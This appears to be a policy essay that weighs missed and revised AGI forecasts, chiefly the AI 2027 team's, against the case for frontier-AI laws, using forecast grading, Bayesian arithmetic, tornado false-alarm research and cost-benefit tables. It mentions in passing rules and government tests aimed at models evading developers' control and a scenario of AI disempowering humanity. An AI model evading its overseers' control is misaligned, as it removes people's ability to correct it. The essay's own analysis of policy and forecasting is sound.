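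The papers also attributed the new dates to the wrong person. The model's website opened with Lifland's inputs, and Lifland had always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. A reader of the Examiner would have thought the coding forecast had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. Each man's own forecasts changed less than that. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland's median for the coding milestone went from 2030 to early 2032, but the later figure is for the slightly easier version, so the true slip was somewhat larger.

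Some coverage was much worse. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. April was the month the scenario came out, in 2025, and even in its darker ending people survive until 2030. Inc. then reported that he was "going back" on this prediction and now expected superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling". Anyone who learned of the forecast from such articles would reasonably conclude that Kokotajlo had predicted a date for the end of the world and then abandoned it.

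Lifland and colleagues conceded that they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. The Examiner's article was more accurate than its headline. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. The team wrote to each publication's general contact address, but only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

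### Checking the scenario against events

Unlike a bare date, a detailed scenario gives people predictions they can test before the date arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the pace of real events with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction. A score of 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The combined score was about 0.65.

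Lifland and Kokotajlo then recalculated the scenario's dates at 65% of its original pace. The scenario begins in April 2025 and shows AI taking over coding around the start of 2027, some 21 months later. At the slower pace, those 21 months become 32, so AI takes over coding at the end of 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment the take-off ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

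The average combines very different results. The team expected the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at two months at most. This supports Sacks, who had stressed how close together the companies were.

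The team's score on METR's time horizons depends on which predicted curve is used. The team chose a stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By that measure, growth was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. But the graph the team originally shared contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. The corrected figure is a better guide to whether the model works, though the lower one is a fairer grade for what the team told the public.

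The score also depends on the method of averaging. The figure of 0.65 gives equal weight to categories such as revenue and computing power. A simple average of all fifteen predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them were about computing power, and the authors thought this gave the subject too much weight. To their credit, they chose the less flattering number. They were still grading their own predictions, though, and some of the verbal ones they counted as correct were easy, as they admitted in one case.

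By August 2026 the score had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. However, they had dropped the older predictions from the test, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these, the SWE-bench forecast, was among the scenario's clearest misses. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the improvement may come from the change in what was counted. The update also recorded new misses. It found no sign that China had concentrated its AI companies into a single national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least on the survey chosen to measure it.

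### The move back to earlier dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the April 2026 revision mostly on evidence about programming. They adopted METR's new time-horizon estimates and added results for newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also cited sales of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

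One change was more subjective. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but after seeing Opus 4.6 he lowered this to one year. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at a steady four months each accounts for more than six months of a total revision of about a year and a half. A sceptic may fairly say that a good part of the revision rests on one man's impression of one model, but should then also discount the 2025 delay, much of which rested on changes to the team's own assumptions.

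The August update relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Its preferred measure was coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work when they have AI to help them. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the team assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift today is *u*, the excess doubles every *d* months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait in months is

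*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives a date in the spring of 2028.

The result is sensitive to the starting uplift. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, the wait is 33 months and the date is spring 2029. The evidence for rapid growth came largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues thought the employees probably overestimated their gains, but argued that a constant bias would not explain the growth.

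Overall, the team's dates became slightly earlier in August. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Both figures were about ten percentage points lower than the model's, because he thought the model understated the uncertainty.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The team admitted that it had not been clear about this before and that some members' assumptions had differed from what its documents implied. The new condition is sensible for a group that wants governments to slow AI development, but it also makes the forecast harder to refute. If AGI is late after a long pause in development, the team can say that the condition did not hold. In autumn 2026, the August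 update was still the latest timelines update on the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported the April move in the week it came out and gave the right medians for the right milestone, which several national newspapers had failed to do in January. Anyone who had cited the delay as evidence against AGI should have told their readers about the reversal. If they count a delay of two or three years against short timelines, they must also give weight to a move of a year and a half in the other direction, at least in proportion.

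### What a passed date should cost a forecaster

Even if 2027 ends without AGI, how much that should damage the team depends on how confident its members were. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally. Forecaster A gave AGI a 20% chance by a certain date, and forecaster B gave it 2%. The date passes without AGI. A had given that outcome an 80% chance and B had given it 98%, so trust in A should fall from 50% to

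0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) = 45%.

If A had instead given AGI a 90% chance, the calculation would be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), and trust in A would drop to about 9%.

Lifland is close to the first version of A. In June 2025, in a post that FutureSearch quotes, he gave AGI by 2027 a 15–20% chance. Kokotajlo was bolder. If his median of 2028 meant, say, a 40% chance by the end of 2027, then the absence of AGI by that date should reduce trust in him to 38%. He should accept that real loss of credibility, but it would leave much of his credibility intact. The title, however, encourages people to judge both men as if they had said 90%.

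Each year without AGI is evidence against a forecast that spreads its probability over many years. One such year proves little, and sceptics reasonably complain that a forecast spread widely enough can never be shown wrong, but the evidence accumulates. If forecasters A and B start out equally trusted, and A keeps giving AGI a 20% chance for each new year while B says 2%, five years without AGI reduce trust in A to 27%. A gains trust only if AGI arrives, and an arrival in the first year would have raised that trust to 91%.

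Confident sceptics run the same risk if AGI arrives sooner than they expect. Marcus's claim that AGI will not arrive during Trump's second term could be proved wrong by January 2029. Suppose we trusted two forecasters equally, and one had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving by then while the other had given it 40%. If AGI arrived in time, our trust in the first would fall from 50% to about 2%.

Anthropic, which wrote that it "expects" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, is much more exposed to the charge of a failed forecast than the *AI 2027* team. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noted that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50%, and predicted that the forecast would be clearly false by mid-2027. It also predicted that by early 2027 AI would roughly double the speed of research engineering at leading AI companies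 and would complete, more often than not, tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. Someone can therefore be nearly certain that a company will miss its date and still expect AI to be very capable by then.

Other forecasts were spread out in the same way as the team's. In April 2025, the most likely time for AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031. FutureSearch, which had worked on the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted at the time that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. One of its reasons was that AI companies might prefer selling products to consumers over using their best systems for their own research.

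By October 2025, FutureSearch saw the other forecasters' delays as slight evidence that it had been right. One of those forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had moved his median for AI that can do almost all remote jobs from about three years away to about four. But FutureSearch also noted that if the take-off came in 2029 or 2032, as its colleagues now believed, their forecasts would have been more accurate than its own. A forecaster who wrongly predicted 2027 can still be closer to the truth than people who said it would take decades.

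Benchmark forecasts for 2025 offer limited evidence about which forecasters should change their views. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concluded that overestimating benchmark scores gave forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. Individual forecasters might have to, since those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains than the rest.

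## Does a wrong date show that the rules are wrong?

If AGI comes later than some people forecast, that does not by itself show that a law on frontier models is a mistake. That conclusion needs further premises, which opponents of regulation often leave out. Sacks's August 2025 post did not mention a law at all. The missing premises could be about whom to trust, what the rules were for, or the best time to act, and each version of the argument needs different evidence.

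### Whom to trust about the danger

The argument from credibility, put as strongly as possible, runs like this:

1. Prominent people who warn about AI said that AGI would arrive by a certain date, and it did not.
2. When a confident forecast fails, we should trust the forecaster less on closely related questions.
3. How dangerous AGI would be is closely related to when it will come, and the same people answer both questions with similar methods.
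4. Legislators cannot check the danger for themselves, so they have to rely on these people.
5. Therefore, legislators should give less weight to the warnings and to the case for laws that rests on them.

The argument is hard to dismiss because its conclusion is only that the warnings deserve less weight. The second premise, that a missed date should count against the forecaster, is clearly right, although how much it should count depends on how confident the forecaster was. The first premise, that the missed dates came from people calling for regulation, is weaker than it looks, because the clearest missed date was Musk's, and he was not using it to argue for a law.

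A writer who shares the safety advocates' worries asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and reported in a 2025 essay that no reply met the writer's standard. The writer admitted that the standard was high, and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them already on the writer's side. But several critics who had accused the advocates of crying wolf had not cited such a prediction either. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would emerge within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot fail before 2043.

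Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a superintelligent AI could quickly disempower humanity, has repeatedly refused to give a date. He therefore cannot miss one, but critics can fairly complain that nobody could ever prove him wrong. The essay's author instead set a deadline, conceding that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf.

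The request on Twitter turned up a better target for critics. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. Developers who could not prove such a model "absolutely trustworthy" would have had to pause work on it or even withdraw it. By Epoch AI's estimate, Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, had already passed the lower figure. That threshold now looks far too low, since the laws in California, New York and the EU start at levels a hundred or a thousand times higher. This does not make the proposal a failed prediction, because it can make sense to guard against something unlikely. But legislators have to decide which models need heavy regulation, and a mistake about that is much more relevant to their decision than a mistake about the date of AGI. Critics who doubt the advocates'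 judgement would therefore do better to collect examples like this one.

The third premise, that the date and the danger are closely related, is only partly true. The date depends on how fast AI improves, while the danger depends on whether people can control very capable systems and on what others would do with them. Someone can therefore be wrong about the date and right about the danger. However, some people fear AGI mainly because a rapid take-off would leave no time to correct mistakes. If progress is slower than they expected, they should lower their estimate of the danger as well as move the date.

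A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity provides some direct evidence on whether accuracy about the near future helps to identify whom to trust about distant dangers. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and subject experts, and the two groups disagreed widely about the long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups had done about equally well overall. Their short-term records therefore gave no reason to prefer one group's view of the long-term risks. But only some of the questions were about AI, and individuals' accuracy could still be related to their views on risk even though the group averages were similar.

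### False alarms about the weather

People who accuse safety advocates of crying wolf often add that false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle how people should respond to a warning. Researchers have tested the claim mostly on weather warnings, and they disagree about whether it holds.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 harmed more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings proved false, after allowing for other differences such as the tornado's strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

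Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when a warning came, so they could only infer that people had stopped taking shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), came closer by interviewing people within a month of a warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, but they did not seem to know that they had more false alarms. Nearly two-thirds of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the link to behaviour, partly because they could not explain how a rate that people misperceive would influence what they do.

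A larger study found no such link. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, nearly nine in ten warnings in a respondent's county had been false. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say that they had acted. Respondents may have overstated how often they acted, but the result makes it hard to claim that the cry-wolf effect is universal.

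An experiment, unlike a survey, can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most students also got advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached a certain level. That level differed between groups.

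The best level is 20%. Salting always costs $1,000, and not salting costs an average of $5,000 times the chance of frost, so salting is cheaper whenever that chance is above 1,000 / 5,000. The next table shows what would have happened to someone who always followed the advice. There were 18 freezing nights in all.

| Advice to salt when the chance of frost is at least | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Play money left at the end |
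|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 |

The best advice was wrong 64% of the time. Advice with fewer false alarms would have missed more freezing nights and left the students with less money. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a warning system is bad. When the precaution is minor and the possible loss is large, a good system gives many false alarms.

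The 354 students in the analysis showed a moderate cry-wolf effect. On a six-point scale, average trust rose from 2.33 in the group with the most false alarms to 2.76 in the group with the fewest. But students in the two middle groups followed the advice more closely than those at either extreme, and raising the level from 20% to 30% did not significantly change how well students decided. Telling them the chance of frost helped much more. Among students who got the 20% advice, it cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991 and made them more willing to follow the advice. The stakes were only play money and a few dollars in prizes. False alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment cannot show what happens when nearly every warning fails.

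For AI, the most useful experiment may be one that measures separately how revised forecasts and wrong forecasts affect trust. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn had students advise schools on whether to close for snow. Each student saw forecasts made two days and one day ahead, learned how much snow had fallen, and rated their trust in the forecasts. In the first of three experiments, a change between the two forecasts lowered average trust from 3.21 to 3.07 on a six-point scale. An error in the final forecast lowered it from 3.35 to 2.93, three times as much. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the errors were two inches of snow and the changes averaged an inch and a half. But it suggests that forecasters who learn something new should say so, even if they look inconsistent.

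Burgeno and Joslyn give an example of how delaying a revision can backfire. In October 2016, forecasters warned of destructive winds in western Washington State. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately soften the public forecast. The storm moved away from the coast, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration. If the *AI 2027* team had kept its original dates through 2025 for the sake of consistency, it would have risked the same accusation. However, changing a snow forecast by one day is very different from changing an AGI forecast by several years, and repeated changes may be more damaging than one.

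AGI forecasts also differ from tornado warnings in ways that help each side. A tornado warning covers a certain place for a short time, and when that time is over the danger has usually passed. AGI may still come after a forecast date passes, so a missed date is weaker evidence against the danger than an expired tornado warning. But tornado forecasters have a record of success. In 2003, according to *False alarms and close calls*, about one American tornado warning in four proved correct, which is often enough to justify taking shelter. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can say what share of AGI warnings is normally right. The reply that even good warning systems give false alarms therefore does not show that AGI forecasting is a good system.

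Safety advocates also cannot defend a missed date by saying their warning prevented the event. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, point out that sound precautions can look like an overreaction when they succeed. Something like this happened with the "millennium bug", which caused little trouble in 2000 because programmers had spent years fixing it. But no regulation stopped AGI from arriving in 2025, so the forecast was wrong.

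Eaves and colleagues also write that people generally keep responding to warnings if they understand the reasons for them, and that some apparent fatigue is really distrust of institutions. In April 2026, several councils in New Zealand declared emergencies before a storm. A local mayor refused to join them, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. He was objecting to the people who issue warnings as much as to the forecast. Some officials who cited GPT-5 against the "Doomers" may have been doing the same, since the administration had opposed AI regulation for months before the model came out.

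### Whether the rules depended on an early date

A second version of the argument does not require anyone to distrust the advocates. It takes them at their word and holds them to it:

1. Supporters justified the rules by saying that AGI was only a few years away.
2. AGI is not a few years away.
3. Without an early AGI, nothing else makes the rules worth their cost.
4. Therefore, the rules are no longer justified.

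This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Supporters cannot dismiss the first premise, because some of them, including Anthropic, used early dates to argue for policy. Missed and revised dates do not establish the second premise. Even Kokotajlo's latest median from the 2025 round of revisions, the end of 2030, was only about five years away at the time.

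For the laws in California, New York and the EU, the third premise is the weakest. None of their duties depends on when AGI arrives, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous whether AGI was two years away or thirty. An opponent can still argue that the laws do too little about present dangers to justify the paperwork. That may be right, but the argument needs evidence of what present models can do and what compliance costs, and a missed AGI date isn't evidence of either.

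The argument is much stronger against emergency measures. Anyone who supports nationalising a company because AGI will arrive in 2027 ought to drop the idea if it will probably arrive in 2040. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Kannegieter allowed that nationalising AI laboratories, restricting foreign researchers and banning certain large models might be necessary if the threat from AGI were only three years away. If the threat is further off, he argued, such steps are unnecessary and could stifle the innovation and collaboration needed to make AI safe. He also worried about what leaders would do if they believed that the fate of the free world would be settled within a few years, and recalled that the fear of one country after another falling to communism had led the United States into Latin American coups and the Vietnam War.

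Some drastic proposals, including the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and Yudkowsky's article in TIME the same year, did not forecast when AGI would come. A missed date cannot refute them directly. But a pause has large downsides and is hard to justify unless the danger is fairly close, so people who change their estimate of AGI's arrival from three years away to twenty should become less willing to support one. The same change should hardly affect their view of a duty to report a serious incident within 15 days.

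Parts of a single law can also differ in how much they depend on expectations about future models. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, the part about models evading their developers' control depended more on such expectations than the part about biological weapons did. If AGI had seemed forty years away at the time, a legislator could reasonably have dropped the part about evading control and kept the rest.

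Legislators can also avoid the problem by tying a strict rule to a test result. A law might require a developer to stop training a model once tests show that it can do most of the work of AI research without help. If AGI arrives twenty years later than expected, the strict rule has no effect in that time and costs little beyond the testing. This works only if the tests are good and somebody runs them from the start, which is a reason to introduce some of the more routine duties early.

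### When to regulate

The argument for waiting is the strongest of the three, because someone can accept that AGI would be dangerous and that its forecasters are honest and still think that it is too early to regulate:

1. The later AGI is likely to come, the less likely it is that a rule adopted now will prevent a disaster in the next few years.
2. In the meantime, people will learn more about the dangers and about which rules work.
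3. Laws based on poor evidence are costly, and legislators seldom repeal them.
4. Legislators will still be able to act in time.
5. Therefore, the later AGI is likely to come, the stronger the case for regulating later.

A simple calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose that, until AGI arrives, it has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is

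1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

With a median 3 years away, the chance of arrival within five years is 69%. With a median 10 years away, it is 29%.

Suppose a legislature is considering a five-year rule. The rule has a fixed total cost and prevents a given loss if AGI arrives during those five years. It is worth having if the chance of arrival multiplied by the loss prevented is greater than the cost. The loss must therefore be greater than the cost divided by the chance.

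| Median date of AGI | Chance of arrival within five years | Required ratio of loss averted to cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 69% | 1.5 |
| 5 years away | 50% | 2.0 |
| 10 years away | 29% | 3.4 |
| 20 years away | 16% | 6.3 |

Moving the median from 3 years to 10 weakens the case for the rule but does not eliminate it. The loss averted now has to be 3.4 times the cost instead of 1.5 times. Kokotajlo's revision during 2025, from about 3 years away to about 5, raises the required ratio only from 1.5 to 2.

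These changes are small compared with disagreements about the loss. Suppose a rule costs $100 million over five years and is meant to prevent a single disaster that would cause $1 billion in damage, the figure in SB 53. With a median of 3 years, the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that disaster, once AGI has arrived, by about 15 percentage points. With a median of 10 years, it has to lower the chance by 34 points. If the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, the figures fall to 0.015 and 0.034 points. Whichever date they accept, people who expect a catastrophe on that scale will support the rule and people who think it would prevent nothing will oppose it, so the date decides the matter only for people in between.

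The calculation assumes that AGI is equally likely in every year. Few forecasters believe this, and *AI 2027* does not assume it. The rule might also avert a larger loss if AGI comes suddenly than if it comes after long preparation. The calculation also assumes that the rule does no good before AGI, which understates the value of a law about present models. If a rule recovers half its cost by preventing ordinary harm from existing systems, the loss averted after AGI only has to cover the other half, and the required ratios fall from 1.5 and 3.4 to 0.7 and 1.7.

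Opponents who want to wait are offering a third option, besides adopting a rule now and never adopting one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that two years of research will settle the question. The rule costs $20 million a year, so adopting it now for five years costs $100 million. A legislature that waits will adopt it only if the danger turns out to be real, and will then pay $60 million for the remaining three years, or $30 million on average. Waiting therefore saves an average of $70 million.

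Waiting means two years without protection. The chance that AGI arrives in those two years is 37% if the median is 3 years away and 13% if it is 10 years away. Since there is only a 50% chance that the danger is real, acting at once is better than waiting if the rule would avert a loss of more than about $380 million in the first case and about $1.1 billion in the second. Without the option to wait, the thresholds would be about $290 million and $680 million. The option to wait therefore raises the threshold by about 30% when AGI is near and by almost 60% when it is further off. This supports the opponents and is the best reason to take a later AGI date seriously in deciding when to legislate.

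The example favors opponents in one respect, because it assumes that evidence will arrive even if legislators do nothing to obtain it. Legislators who wait without requiring anything from developers may know little more in two years than they do now, because companies hold much of the relevant information, such as their test results and incident records. Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents reveal some of this information. Opponents who want better evidence before they accept stricter rules therefore have a reason to support such laws in the meantime, although they can still argue about how much companies should have to disclose.

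Another problem with the fourth premise, that legislators can still act in time, is that laws take time to go into effect. In New York, the first duties begin about a year and a half after the legislature's vote. If a rule takes two years to go into effect and the legislature first waits two years for evidence, there is no protection for four years. The chance that AGI arrives within those four years is 60% if the median arrival time is 3 years and 24% if it is 10. Acting at once would shorten the unprotected period to two years.

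A later date can even strengthen the case for slow preparations. An inspectorate with experienced staff and reliable tests might take five years to build. If the median date for AGI is 3 years away, the inspectorate has only a 31% chance of being ready before AGI arrives, and a government might reasonably prefer something quicker and cruder. If the median is 10 years away, the chance is 71%. Kannegieter drew the same conclusion in 2024. He expected a ten-year delay to bring "a decade of progress on AI safety", from technical research to trust between governments, and wrote that such delays "don't mean the world shouldn't care".

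## Who used the argument, and for what purpose

Prominent opponents of AI regulation seldom spelled out any of these arguments in full. Sacks and Krishnan came close in August 2025, when they declared the forecasts wrong soon after GPT-5's release. Over the next eight months, White House officials and technology investors based their arguments mainly on competition with China, compliance costs and conflicting state laws. Some of the bluntest claims that AGI forecasts had failed came from people who wanted to regulate AI.

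### The administration after August 2025

By November 2025 Sacks was attacking the warnings' funders. In a post on X he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", relying on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or even a halt to it. She traces more than $1 billion of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She names Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest donor.

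This money is relevant to judging the advocates' claims. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and also sees enormous benefits in the technology. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers all efforts to study or reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Open Philanthropy also funds technical safety research, so the total includes more than publicity.

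As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. The gap does not show this, because Americans may have been warier before the donors spent anything. A better test would be whether American opinion worsened as the money arrived, and whether people came to share the donors' particular fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors warn about. He gave no figures, but if he is right, Sacks's explanation does not account for most of the distrust.

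In Roytburg's account, Sacks did not mention a missed AGI date. His accusation about donor funding doesn't depend on one, and it cannot show that the warnings are false, because donors can fund accurate warnings as easily as false ones. Similarly, the fact that Sacks is a technology investor doesn't show that he is wrong.

Later that month, Sacks credited AI investment with "half of GDP growth" and warned that a reversal would risk a recession, according to Casey Mock's *Silicon Valley Found a Cure for Accountability* in Tomorrow's Mess. Mock teaches technology policy at Duke University.

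At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, Sacks warned of a "fit of pessimism" in the West. His main worry, quoted in Bove (2026), *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, was that America could lose the race with "1,200 different AI laws in the states". That figure is close to contemporary counts of proposed laws. R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, cited a tracking service that had found more than 1,100 AI-related proposals that year. Legislatures pass only a fraction of proposals, so 1,200 laws were never likely, though even a few dozen conflicting ones could be a real burden for a company that sells in every state.

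On 20 March 2026 the White House published seven recommendations for Congress. One was to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". Free State Foundation (2026), another free-market think tank, called this exactly what the moment required.

None of this depends on when AGI will arrive, and the argument about China fits poorly with the claim that AGI is overhyped. A lead of a few months over China could be worth a great deal if AGI is close, but it matters less if AGI is decades away, and so does any delay a reporting duty might cause. Sacks can consistently reply that ordinary AI is valuable enough to race for, but then pointing to a missed AGI date adds little to his case.

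### Investors and their super PAC

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies and campaigns openly on AI policy. It came nearest to the argument from failed predictions in *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), published on 4 September 2025, four weeks after GPT-5's release. McCune complained of "dramatic speculation about AI turning into killer robots" and wrote that such headlines "don't reflect where the technology actually is today". This claim is about what AI can do now, and McCune did not name a forecaster or a date. Few of the people he was criticising had said that killer robots already existed.

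He also argued that large companies can afford lawyers and fines while start-ups cannot, so heavy regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain. As an example, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and wrote that more than a thousand small banks closed afterward. He attacked New York's RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He asked lawmakers to regulate the use of AI instead of its development and to make regulators prove that a rule is necessary.

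McCune also blamed well-funded advocacy groups for the regulation, as Sacks would two months later. He suggested that some of the groups' backers wanted to hold back competitors. That can happen, but it is a weak objection to the frontier laws that California and New York eventually adopted, because the heaviest duties in those laws apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, not to the five-person business McCune was worried about.

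a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which followed in late 2025, has no AGI forecasts in it, missed or otherwise. The firm explained that its funds run for 10 to 20 years and that it therefore takes a long view. On that horizon it hardly matters whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2031. The firm wanted Congress to take the lead on how companies develop models and the states to police harmful uses. It also suggested that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. So a16z accepted that the risk of a model escaping control deserves a government test, which is more than one would expect from a firm that mocked talk of killer robots.

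The national transparency standard a16z proposed would require much less than California's SB 53. Developers would disclose who built a model, when they released it, how recent its training data is, what it is for, what languages and kinds of input it handles, and its terms of use. The list omits SB 53's main duties, which are publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. If Congress adopted that list and barred states from requiring more, developers would have to tell the public less about dangerous models than California law already requires.

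In its roadmap, a16z claimed that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cyberattacks, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. This argument is poor because defenders do not all improve at the same speed. A hospital with old software and no security staff is worse off when attackers get better tools, even if a large bank gets better tools too. In a later piece, *Who Regulates AI*, the firm returned to its main themes of more than 1,000 state bills, paperwork for start-ups and the global AI race.

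Leading the Future used similar themes in its political campaign. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. On 17 November 2025 it named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). A week later, Mock reported, the super PAC announced $10 million of advertising for a "uniform" national policy that would override state laws. In early 2026 its spokesman told NOTUS that it would back leaders who could "win the race against China" (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*).

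During a debate before the June 2026 primary, Think Big, another PAC with AI industry backing, ran an advertisement that called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests (Fortune, 2026). A Bores supporter wrote in *Consider supporting Alex Bores* that the super PAC had spent millions accusing him of secretly working for the AI industry. This account is partisan, but it is consistent with Fortune's description of the advertisement. Neither source describes any use of a missed AGI date. One likely reason is that the argument would have won few votes. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, and a candidate's alleged ties to the industry are a better target with such voters.

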